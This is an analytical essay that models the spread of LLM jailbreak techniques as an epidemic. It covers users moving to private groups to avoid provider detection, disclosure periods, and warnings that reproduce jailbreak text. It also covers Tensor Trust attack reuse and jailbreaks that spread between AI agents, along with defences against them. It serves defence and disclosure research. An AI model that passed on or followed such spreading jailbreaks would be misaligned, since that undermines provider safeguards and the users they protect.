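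## Moving to private groups and withholding techniques

Users can also react to a technique by changing who they are connected to. Some leave a server or unfollow an account because they want nothing to do with jailbreaks, which tends to raise the technique's epidemic threshold. Others move their sharing to a private group so that the provider won't notice it, which can lower the threshold.

### Dropping contacts who use the technique

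*Epidemic dynamics on an adaptive network* (Gross, Dommar D'Lima and Blasius, 2006) added the first kind of avoidance to an SIS model of disease. At a rate w, a healthy person replaces a link to an infected contact with a link to a randomly chosen healthy person. The total number of links stays the same, but infected people keep losing theirs. The jailbreak equivalent is a user who leaves a Discord server where people share a technique and joins one where nobody does.

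An active user who starts with ⟨k⟩ links has ⟨k⟩e^(−wt) left after time t. Gross and colleagues averaged this over an active period of 1/δ and found the value of β at which each active user produces exactly one more:

β = w/(⟨k⟩(1 − e^(−w/δ)))

If users have 10 links and δ is 1, the threshold is 0.1 when nobody drops contacts and about 0.23 when w is 2.

This formula assumes that every user stays active for the same length of time. If users stop at a constant rate instead, they keep each link to an unaware contact for 1/(w + δ) on average, and the threshold becomes

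β = (w + δ)/⟨k⟩

That gives 0.3 instead of 0.23. Some users then stay active much longer than average, but they have lost most of their links by that time and can't make up for those who stop early. In an illustrative calculation, the more detailed equations in the same paper also give 0.3. Gross and colleagues reported perfect agreement between their formula and their results, probably because the healthy people in their model dropped contacts very quickly. In one case they describe, w was 150 times the removal rate, which makes the two formulas differ by less than 1%.

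In the example community, setting w to twice δ would raise the SIR threshold for β/δ from 0.024 to 0.073 if hubs dropped active contacts as readily as everyone else. A hub with 80 contacts may not bother to drop the one that is active, though. If only ordinary users dropped active contacts, the threshold would rise to just 0.025, because hubs would keep passing the technique to one another. These figures are illustrative.

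To raise the threshold, users also have to be selective about which contacts they drop. Random contact exchange lowers it in the model that Leitch and colleagues describe. In an illustrative case where everyone has 4 links, their formulas imply that a technique with a β/δ between 0.25 and 0.5 can spread only if contacts change fast enough. Members who move between servers for unrelated reasons could therefore help spread a technique that would have died out in a stable community.

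### Why an established technique is harder to stop

Gross and colleagues found that dropping contacts can split the epidemic threshold in two. Above the higher one, the invasion threshold, a new disease can spread from a few cases. Between that and the lower one, the persistence threshold, a new disease dies out, but one that is already common can survive.

The table gives illustrative thresholds for β when users have 10 links and the removal rate is 1. The last two columns come from the detailed equations.

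| Rate of dropping active contacts (w) | Invasion threshold if all users stay active equally long | Invasion threshold with a constant removal rate | Persistence threshold with a constant removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.68 |

Suppose w is 5 and β is 0.5. A technique with only a few users dies out, because each active user produces about 0.83 others. But if two-thirds of the community already uses it, it stays at that level. Users who dropped active contacts have formed links with one another, so an unaware user has about 12 links to other unaware users. When one of them takes up the technique, the technique can spread along 12 links instead of 10, which is just enough to bring R back to 1.

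Avoidance therefore does little to reduce use once a technique is common. In the same example, 78% of users would be active if nobody dropped contacts, and 67% if people did. Gross and colleagues likewise found that faster rewiring hardly reduced the size of an established epidemic. Faster rewiring also made the number of links vary far more among healthy people. With w at 300 times the removal rate, the variance was about 100 times that of a random network, so some healthy people had become hubs.

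Later work supports the two thresholds. *Simulation algorithms for Markovian and non-Markovian epidemics* (2023) reproduced them on networks of 10,000 people by starting some simulations with 1% infected and others with an established epidemic. Shaw and Schwartz (2008), in *Fluctuating epidemics on adaptive networks*, found the same two possible outcomes when people are temporarily immune after recovering. According to *Epidemic processes in complex networks*, both outcomes also appear when people replace an infected contact with anyone at random, healthy or not.

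It is less clear how much avoidance is needed to separate the thresholds. Gross and colleagues reported a gap at every rewiring rate, but in an illustrative calculation with 10 links, their equations produce no gap until the rewiring rate w exceeds about 1.2 times δ. The review *Adaptive Dynamical Networks* (2023) also says that a disease can persist below the invasion threshold only if rewiring is strong enough.

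Like global awareness, avoiding a technique only after it becomes common would not raise the invasion threshold. *Contact processes and moment closure on adaptive networks* (2010) describes a related disease model in which rewiring becomes more effective as the disease spreads.

For jailbreaks, the persistence threshold matters only if users can return to a technique, and it matters less if the provider issues patches. In the example with two-thirds of users active, a patch that left one in ten with a working variant would cut use to about 7% of users. Use would rise briefly to about 10%, then the technique would die out, because it would again have too few users to benefit from the links that avoidance had created. A patch could therefore eliminate a technique that avoidance alone could not, even if some variants still worked.

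Avoidance can also leave a community better protected against the next technique. Yang and colleagues gave people different levels of susceptibility and found that those who were often infected lost links, while resistant people gained them. If one group was several times as susceptible as another, the resistant group had more links on average, by a factor close to the square root of that multiple. If some users took up techniques 13 times as readily as others, the cautious users would therefore end up with about 3.6 times as many links. The invasion threshold would then be higher for a similar technique that arrived later.

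### When secrecy helps a technique spread

Secrecy can reduce both sharing and removal. If sharing falls to a fraction a of its former level and removal to a fraction b, then

new R = (a/b) × old R

If secrecy halves the sharing rate and cuts the removal rate to a quarter, R doubles. Secrecy helps the technique spread whenever it reduces removal by a larger factor than it reduces sharing.

The formula overstates the change when T is high, because an active user can pass a technique to each contact only once. Halving the sharing rate and cutting the removal rate to a quarter would nearly double a T of 5%, to about 9.5%, but would raise a T of 33% only to 50%.

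Secrecy also cannot stop users from losing interest. In the earlier calculation, bans made up slightly more than half of all removal, so if secrecy prevented every ban, removal would fall to about 45% of its former level. With sharing halved as well, R would rise by only about 10%. If the provider had hardly been banning anyone, the same secrecy would cut R in half.

Even that may overstate what a private group can achieve. A provider can no longer read what members post to one another, but it still sees the conversations in which they use the technique. Moving to a private server protects users only from detection that relies on public posts or on reports from other forum members. If people run an open model on their own computers, however, the provider sees none of those conversations.

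In the example community, the effect of secrecy on R depends almost entirely on whether the hubs become secretive. If only the 50 hubs halved their sharing and cut their removal rate by three quarters, R would almost double for a technique with a low T. If only the 950 ordinary users did so, R would rise by about 3%. These figures are illustrative, and they assume that a secretive hub still reaches all its contacts, only less often. A hub that moved to a small server would lose most of them.

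Secrecy can slow a technique's spread even while raising its R. Suppose that R is 2 and users stay active for 10 days on average, so the number of active users doubles about every 7 days. If secrecy halves the rate of sharing and cuts the rate of removal to a quarter, users stay active for 40 days and R rises to 4, but the doubling time lengthens to about 9 days. Slow growth in a private group is therefore weak evidence that a technique is close to dying out.

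### From one private group to the next

Inside a private server, a technique may be well above the epidemic threshold because everyone can read every post. To spread more widely, it also has to move between servers. Suppose it reaches 40 members of a typical server, and each has a 2% chance of taking it to a new one. It then spreads from each server to 0.8 others on average and eventually dies out. If the chance is 3%, it spreads from each server to 1.2 others on average and can keep spreading. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a rule against sharing outside the group could contain a technique even if a few members broke it.

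Shen and colleagues found Discord users who explicitly asked others not to post certain prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. One family of prompts that began on Discord took 142 days to reach Reddit and 109 days to reach websites, compared with an average lag of 23 days for websites.

The family first appeared on 3 April 2023 and last appeared on 9 September. For more than two-thirds of that time it was seen only on Discord, and it didn't reach Reddit until about 17 days before the last sighting. The delay fits what the users had asked for, but a family might also stay on one platform because few people elsewhere want it.

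There is no sign that secrecy made this family last longer. Its prompts were recorded over 159 days, compared with an average of 208 for the larger families, and came from 22 accounts, close to the larger families' average of 24. But people may have kept using the prompts after they stopped posting them, and one family is too little evidence to estimate a or b.

Privacy may also encourage people to share more within the group. Discord accounts published an average of 2.6 jailbreak prompts, compared with 2.2 ordinary ones, and Shen and colleagues thought the enclosed setting might explain the difference. On one server, three accounts posted all 61 jailbreak prompts. A group with so few contributors could run out of new techniques if one or two of them left.

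Many users have since moved to Discord because Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, not because they wanted secrecy. Their sharing may still have become less visible to providers. For these users, any fall in b would be a side effect of the ban and would partly offset the loss of their old audience.

### Withholding a technique until a patch

Someone who discovers a technique may keep it private for a limited time so that the provider can fix it. Security researchers call this a disclosure period. In July 2026, a well-known jailbreaker announced plans to withhold a technique for such a period. The announcement alone does not show whether a provider received the details or patched the technique in time.

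A disclosure period works against a technique only if the discoverer reports it to the provider. A discoverer who tells only the provider does not spread the technique to other users and makes a patch more likely. Without a report, withholding the technique only delays its spread until publication.

The main risk is that somebody else finds the technique first. For illustration, if others discovered it independently once every 60 days on average, the chance of at least one discovery would be about 39% within 30 days and 78% within 90. A long disclosure period gives the provider more time to respond but makes it more likely that someone else will find the technique and share it.

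Some techniques are too simple to keep private. Willison (2026) relayed an account by the security researcher Kate Moussouris that the jailbreak behind the export controls on Fable 5 was an ordinary request about code. Many developers could have made the same request without knowing it counted as a jailbreak.

Specialists also hold techniques that the public never sees. The security vendor 0DIN reports in *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* (2026) that it already had 11 jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 when a single public one drew attention. It counted 130 for the older model Opus 4.7 and 91 for Opus 4.8. The Fable 5 figure is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access before testing had finished. A count of public posts can therefore miss most working techniques, although those in a vendor's catalogue aren't necessarily circulating among users.

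The withdrawal of Fable 5 gave jailbreakers a new reason for restraint, since a jailbreak that attracted enough attention could make everyone lose access to a model. But they cannot easily predict which jailbreaks will have that effect. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reported that Amazon found the same behaviour in every frontier model it tested, including its own. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that in July the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol within hours. OpenAI opened the model to the public that same week.

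### When users stop reporting

People who want to keep using a technique have a good reason not to report it, because a report may lead to a patch. Others may see no benefit in reporting. In August 2025, Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models on X instead of submitting it privately, according to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025). OpenAI had launched a $500,000 challenge for people who found new risks in those models. GPT-OSS was a poor test of willingness to report, because anyone could download the models and no patch would reach the copies people already had.

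When patches depend on reports, a technique gains r/c active users on average before the patch. Moving to a private group can reduce both the growth rate r and the reporting rate c. The earlier example had a doubling time of 3 days and an average gain of about 231 users. Suppose users in a private group share half as much but still stay active for 10 days on average. The doubling time lengthens to nearly 11 days, and if the reporting rate stays the same, the average gain falls to about 66 users.

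If c also falls to a tenth of its former level, the average gain rises to about 655. The technique spreads much more slowly but reaches almost three times as many users before the patch. In this example, secrecy helps a technique reach more users if reporting falls below about 28% of its former level. All these figures are illustrative.

As before, reporting affects a technique's reach but not its threshold. A lack of reports matters less if the provider also searches for techniques itself, but a provider that relied on searching public forums would lose that protection too when users moved to private groups.

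No public data seem to show whether users are reporting less. A drop in reports could mean that fewer techniques work, that fewer people use them, or that users have become more secretive. A provider could tell these apart by searching its logs for each technique and dividing the number of reports by the number of users it finds. If that ratio fell while the number of users held steady, people would be keeping quiet about techniques they still used.

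## When a warning also spreads the technique

News of a jailbreak may include the jailbreak itself, whereas news of a disease does not infect the people who hear it. A user who pastes a prompt into a post to warn others gives every reader a working copy. In the awareness models discussed so far, a warning can only make people more careful.

### A model with active users and warners

Suppose that everyone who sees the text of a technique has m contacts who have not seen it. With probability q, a person who sees the text becomes an active user and passes it to each of those contacts with probability hA. Everyone else declines to use the technique but may share the text in a warning, and it reaches each contact this way with probability hW. These warners differ from the avoiders discussed so far, who do not share the technique.

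On average, the number of new people to whom each person shows the text is

R = m(q·hA + (1 − q)·hW)

The text keeps spreading if R is above 1. A single average is enough because everyone who sees the text is assumed to be equally likely to take it up, whoever showed it to them.

Suppose m is 5, q is 10% and hA is 30%. If warners never include the text, R is 0.15 and the technique soon disappears. If they pass the text to 20% of their contacts, R is 1.05, of which warners contribute 0.9, and the technique can spread. A tenth of the people who see the text become active users, so the number of active users grows with the audience.

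With these values, R reaches 1 when hW is about 19%. Warnings can also do harm below that point, as the table shows for a technique that starts with one active user. All the figures are illustrative.

| Chance that a warner passes the text to a contact (hW) | R for the text | Further people who see it | Further active users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.15 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 3.8 | 0.38 |
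| 15% | 0.83 | 8.6 | 0.86 |
| 20% | 1.05 | Can keep growing | Can keep growing |

A warning probably discourages some readers from using the technique. If only 2% of people who receive the text in a warning take it up, instead of 10%, the average number of further active users at an hW of 15% falls from 0.86 to 0.29. That is still more than the 0.18 expected if warners left the text out, because the warnings show it to people who would not otherwise have seen it.

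The result can reverse for a technique that nearly everyone will see anyway. If 1,000 people all first see it from active users, 100 take it up. If half of them first see it in a warning and decide then whether to use it, 60 of the 1,000 take it up. Including the text in warnings is therefore most harmful when a technique is obscure and could not spread without them.

Making people less willing to use a technique also does little to stop its text from circulating if warners do most of the copying. With hW at 20%, halving q lowers R only from 1.05 to 1.025. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a paper on AI trading agents, describes a similar problem. It defines R as k·p, where k is the number of agents that read each message and p is the chance that a reader follows a malicious instruction and passes it on. But uncompromised agents can also repeat what a compromised agent wrote, and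 defences that protect individual agents do not prevent this.

There seem to be no public data on how often people who warn about jailbreaks include the jailbreak text, so it is unknown whether hW is typically near 1% or 20%. A few large accounts could matter more than the average rate, because a large account that includes the text in a warning may show it to all its contacts at once.

### Warnings that leave out the text

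A warning without the text adds nothing to R in this model, and it can create avoiders before the technique arrives. The closest disease model is Newman's from 2005, described in *Epidemic processes in complex networks*. In that model, two diseases pass through the same network one after the other, and the second can infect only people the first missed. The warning corresponds to the first disease and the technique to the second.

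Suppose a warning with a transmissibility of 5% spreads through the example community before the technique does, and everyone who hears it refuses the technique. The warning reaches 13% of users, but these include about 85% of the hubs. The transmissibility the technique needs to spread widely then rises from 2.4% to about 13%. In a network where everyone has 4 links, a warning that reaches 54% of users raises this threshold only from 33% to 49%. Most of the protection in the example community therefore comes from warning the hubs. These figures are illustrative.

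The calculation holds only if the warning reaches users before the technique does. A general warning about account bans could arrive in time, but a warning about a particular technique usually starts too late. A warning that omits the jailbreak's text may also send curious readers to look for it in a prompt library, and for some techniques a description works as well as the text. The jailbreak behind the export controls on Fable 5 was reportedly an ordinary request about code, so an accurate description would have let readers reproduce it.

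### What happened when software flaws were published

Computer security researchers have argued for decades about a similar choice. Under full disclosure, the person who finds a software flaw tells everyone at once. Under limited disclosure, the finder first tells the software's maker or security companies, so they can prepare a fix.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms to compare attacks on software flaws under full or limited disclosure. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the firms, and the risk of a first attack was higher. The total volume of attacks was about the same under both policies, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws started sooner but ended sooner.

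Full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many flaws, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overstretched security staff. The launch of a new AI model may be similarly busy, since many people try to jailbreak it at once. The evidence is observational, however, and the flaws that finders chose to publish immediately may have differed from the rest.

Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, studied flaws that attackers had exploited in secret before public disclosure. In records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software, they found 18 such flaws, including 11 that nobody had previously known were exploited that early. The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, and in that time 15 of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

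Part of that increase may come from a change in what they counted. Before disclosure, they counted downloads of the malicious files, and afterwards they counted antivirus detections, which may pick up attacks that the download records missed. But they also found that, of all the flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011 that attackers later exploited, 42% were attacked within 30 days, so attackers evidently watched for new disclosures.

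Publishing a jailbreak could have a faster effect than publishing a software flaw, because readers can paste the jailbreak into a chat window, while exploiting the flaw may still require writing a program. Users' own jailbreak attempts are hardly more complex than ordinary messages, so Creo and colleagues worry that academic papers may be the only source of new and highly complex jailbreaks. They warn that one published breakthrough could spread among ordinary users and cause widespread harm before providers adapt.

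### The case for publishing everything

Bilge and Dumitras explain that supporters of full disclosure accept that it increases attacks, at least at first, and count on the increase to give companies a reason to fix flaws quickly. Companies do seem to prioritize flaws that are public or soon will be. An earlier study that Bilge and Dumitras cite found that 80% of the flaws disclosed in 2007 had been discovered more than 30 days before disclosure, which suggests that many finders waited before disclosing them.

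In a post for LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham say that their results do not necessarily favour limited disclosure. Attacks ended sooner under full disclosure, and since attackers give up on a flaw when attacks stop working, this suggests that full disclosure also speeds up countermeasures. They add that secrets are hard to keep once shared, that some attackers may have found the flaw already, and that there is no clear division between people who should know about it and people who should not.

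Each of these arguments partly holds for jailbreaks. Private reports to AI companies have sometimes produced only an automated reply. Researchers have trained detectors on jailbreaks that users published. Public pressure could also end the use of a jailbreak sooner than it ends attacks on a software flaw, because an AI company can patch its model for everyone at once, while software users may take months to install a fix.

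The argument's main weakness is that most readers of a published jailbreak cannot use the text to protect anyone. A firm that learns of a flaw in its software can switch the software off or block the attack, but an ordinary chatbot user can do neither. A developer who has built a product on the model may be able to add a filter. The provider needs the full text, but can get it from a private report.

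Whether publication reduces use depends on how much sooner it brings the patch. Suppose publication gives a technique ten times as many early users, and the number of users doubles every 3 days. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so the patch would have to come about 10 days earlier to leave no more users at the time of the patch than there would have been without publication. With these illustrative numbers, publication is better if the provider would otherwise ignore a report for a month, but not if it would fix the problem within a week.

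Researchers have not settled whether disclosure improves security, even for software. Bilge and Dumitras cite one study that found that it does and another, with more limited data, that could not find equally strong evidence. Two teams that analysed the incentives with game theory reached opposite conclusions about whether fixes would follow disclosure immediately.

### Repair and reuse in Tensor Trust

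Tensor Trust shows both effects of disclosure in the same people, because the game gave players the full text of every attack on their accounts. Chen and colleagues followed 12,531 breaches, counting only the first time each family of similar texts hijacked a particular account. In 27% of these breaches, the account's owner was active in the game within the next week. The table shows what those owners did.

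| Response to a breach | Within an hour | Within a week |
|---|---|---|
| Put a changed defence in place | 32% | 78% |
| Tested the attack on their own defence | 20% | 42% |
| Used the attack against another player | 15% | 45% |

Counting each player equally, however often they were breached, lowers the weekly figures to 74%, 38% and 39%. The last row is much higher than the 10% reuse rate given earlier for successful attacks, partly because it leaves out owners who stayed away and counts close variants as well as exact copies.

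The repairs worked, though not completely. After a breach, attacks from the same family succeeded 52% of the time until the owner changed the defences, and 22% of the time afterwards. The success rate of the same families against other players hardly changed. In the 203 breaches that allowed the closest comparison, success fell by 24.5 percentage points more for the repaired accounts than for others (95% interval 13.3 to 36.2). The exact text that had caused a breach still succeeded in 36% of attempts after the repair, down from 86%.

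Players who repaired a defence protected only their own account, but a copied attack could threaten any other account. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that a security tool could describe the technique and the instruction it defeated without showing the attack's full text, or could release the text only after the owner has changed the defence. They also suggest letting owners test a revised defence against the attack without being able to copy the attack, since many players ran such tests, usually after changing their defence.

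Nobody has tested these proposals. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a summary may still teach the technique and that withholding the text may slow repairs. Their data give some reason for doubt. Few players used a related text after either a near-miss or a successful attack, and they were about as likely to do so in both cases. Those who did may have picked up an idea, which a good description would also convey. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that would randomly give people the full text, a summary or delayed access, then measure both repair and reuse.

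Most people who see the text on a jailbreak forum can't repair the model. The case for leaving the text out is therefore stronger than in the game, where hiding it could have left players less able to defend themselves.

### Counter-messages that spread by the same route

Community members might try to stop a technique by spreading a message against it through the same forums and servers. If each person accepts whichever arrives first and then ignores the other, the technique and the message compete for the same people. *Competing epidemics on complex networks* (Karrer and Newman, 2011) analyses two diseases that spread at the same time, when catching either gives immunity to both. In most cases, the faster-growing disease dominated and the other reached only a vanishing share of the network. Both start from a few cases and grow exponentially, so a modest difference in speed becomes a very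 large difference in case numbers.

They also found conditions under which both diseases become epidemics. The warning calculation above suggests how. In the 4-link network, once a warning has reached 54% of users, the threshold is 49%, so a slower technique with a T of 60% could still spread among the rest.

If people can switch back and forth between a technique and a counter-message, driving out the technique may take much more than starting the counter-message. *May the Best Meme Win!* (2013) finds two thresholds for a newcomer facing an established rival. Above the lower one, the newcomer survives alongside the rival, and above the higher one, it eliminates the rival. In one simulation, the newcomer had to spread about 3 times as readily to survive as it would have needed to without a rival, and about 6.6 times as readily to eliminate the rival. These multiples depend on the networks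 and on the strength of the rival.

A head start can also decide the outcome. *Competitive epidemic networks with multiple survival-of-the-fittest outcomes* (Ye, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) proves that for almost any network on which one virus spreads, there is a network for its competitor that lets either virus win, depending on how many people each has infected at the start. A counter-message that would have won by starting first may therefore fail against an established technique.

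Counter-messages alone look less promising in research on false news. In the model in *Debunking Rumors in Networks* (2020), checking a message takes effort, and a rumour survives however small that effort is. Adding more true messages does not remove the rumour in the long run, and rewarding people for checking works better. *A Stochastic ISCS Markov Model for Fake News Propagation* (2026) likewise finds that a large share of fact-checkers limits spread most, although it assumes that fact-checkers are always right and that everyone mixes freely. *Network segregation in a model of misinformation and fact checking* (2016) derives a threshold for the probability that people verify a hoax.

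These results do not carry over to a jailbreak that works. Someone who checks a false story learns that it is false and may stop spreading it, but checking a working jailbreak means trying it and finding that it works. Fact-checking becomes useful only after a patch, when users who test the technique find that it fails and can truthfully tell others not to bother. Until then, a counter-message has to rely on the risk of a ban or on disapproval.

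### Thresholds for AI agents

Researchers have published an explicit threshold for jailbreaks that pass between AI agents. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cowpox*, studied simulated agents that are randomly paired in each round of conversation. One agent in each pair asks a question and passes on an image from its memory, and the other answers. An infected questioner infects its partner with probability β, and infected agents recover with probability γ per round. If r is the infected share, the equation, which comes from earlier work, is

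dr/dt = βr(1 − r)/2 − γr

The factor of 2 appears because an infected agent can pass on the image only when it asks the question, which is half the time. When r is small, infection grows only if β/2 exceeds γ, so it persists if β is above 2γ and settles at a share of 1 − 2γ/β. For example, if γ is 0.2, a β of 0.6 leaves a third of the agents infected, while at a β of 0.3 the infection dies out. This is the SIS threshold again, with γ in place of δ and an average of half a usable contact per round.

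The *Cowpox* defence relies on a few agents that check for harmful output and create a harmless "cure" image. Other agents retrieve the cure in place of the infected image and pass it on. Let ε be the probability that a cured questioner cures an infected partner, and η the probability that an infected questioner reinfects a cured one. If infected agents never recover unaided and the cure spreads equally well to uninfected agents, the cured share c follows

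dc/dt = [εc(1 − c) − ηrc]/2

The infected share r can't exceed 1 − c, so c keeps rising towards 1 whenever ε is greater than η. The cure therefore eventually reaches nearly all agents if it converts infected agents more readily than they reinfect cured ones, whatever the value of β.

The tests used 128 agents, four of which the defenders controlled. After 50 rounds, at most about 3% of agents were infected with the defence, compared with at least 93% without it. But even with the defence, between 84% and 92% had been infected at some point in the first 32 rounds. The cure began to spread only after the infection had reached a defended agent, which was too late to protect most of the others.

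*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026) states a stricter condition. The cure must convert infected agents more readily than the infection spreads to uninfected agents, and more readily than the infection returns to cured ones. The first requirement is unnecessary under the assumptions in *Cowpox*, though a high β would let more agents become infected before the cure caught up.

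They also object that a spreading cure makes agents behave alike, because they all end up retrieving the same image. In their alternative, each agent simulates its own future conversations, checks whether its responses have become suspiciously uniform, and deletes the material responsible. This raises γ without spreading anything. In their tests, at most 5.47% of agents were ever infected, while the *Cowpox* defence often let nearly all of them become infected at some point.

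A warning given in advance can also protect agents. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that agents spread by persuading one another, including in teams of six working on a shared coding project. A brief warning about such ideas in an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune to them.

Human users are unlikely to respond so reliably. Agents are built to follow their instructions, but a forum member can ignore a warning or become curious because of it. Papadopoulos and colleagues also point out that in earlier work on jailbreaks spreading between agents, the system's shared memory copied the jailbreaks, so no agent had to be persuaded. A person decides whether to use a technique and whether to share it, and these decisions determine q, hA and hW.

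The agents in *Cowpox* also meet partners at random, so there are no hubs, and they recover when the infecting image drops out of their memory, which holds about ten images. People who have read a jailbreak can save it, and no cure can delete their copy. So although the equations have the same form, a β or γ measured in these simulations can't be used to estimate the rates among users.
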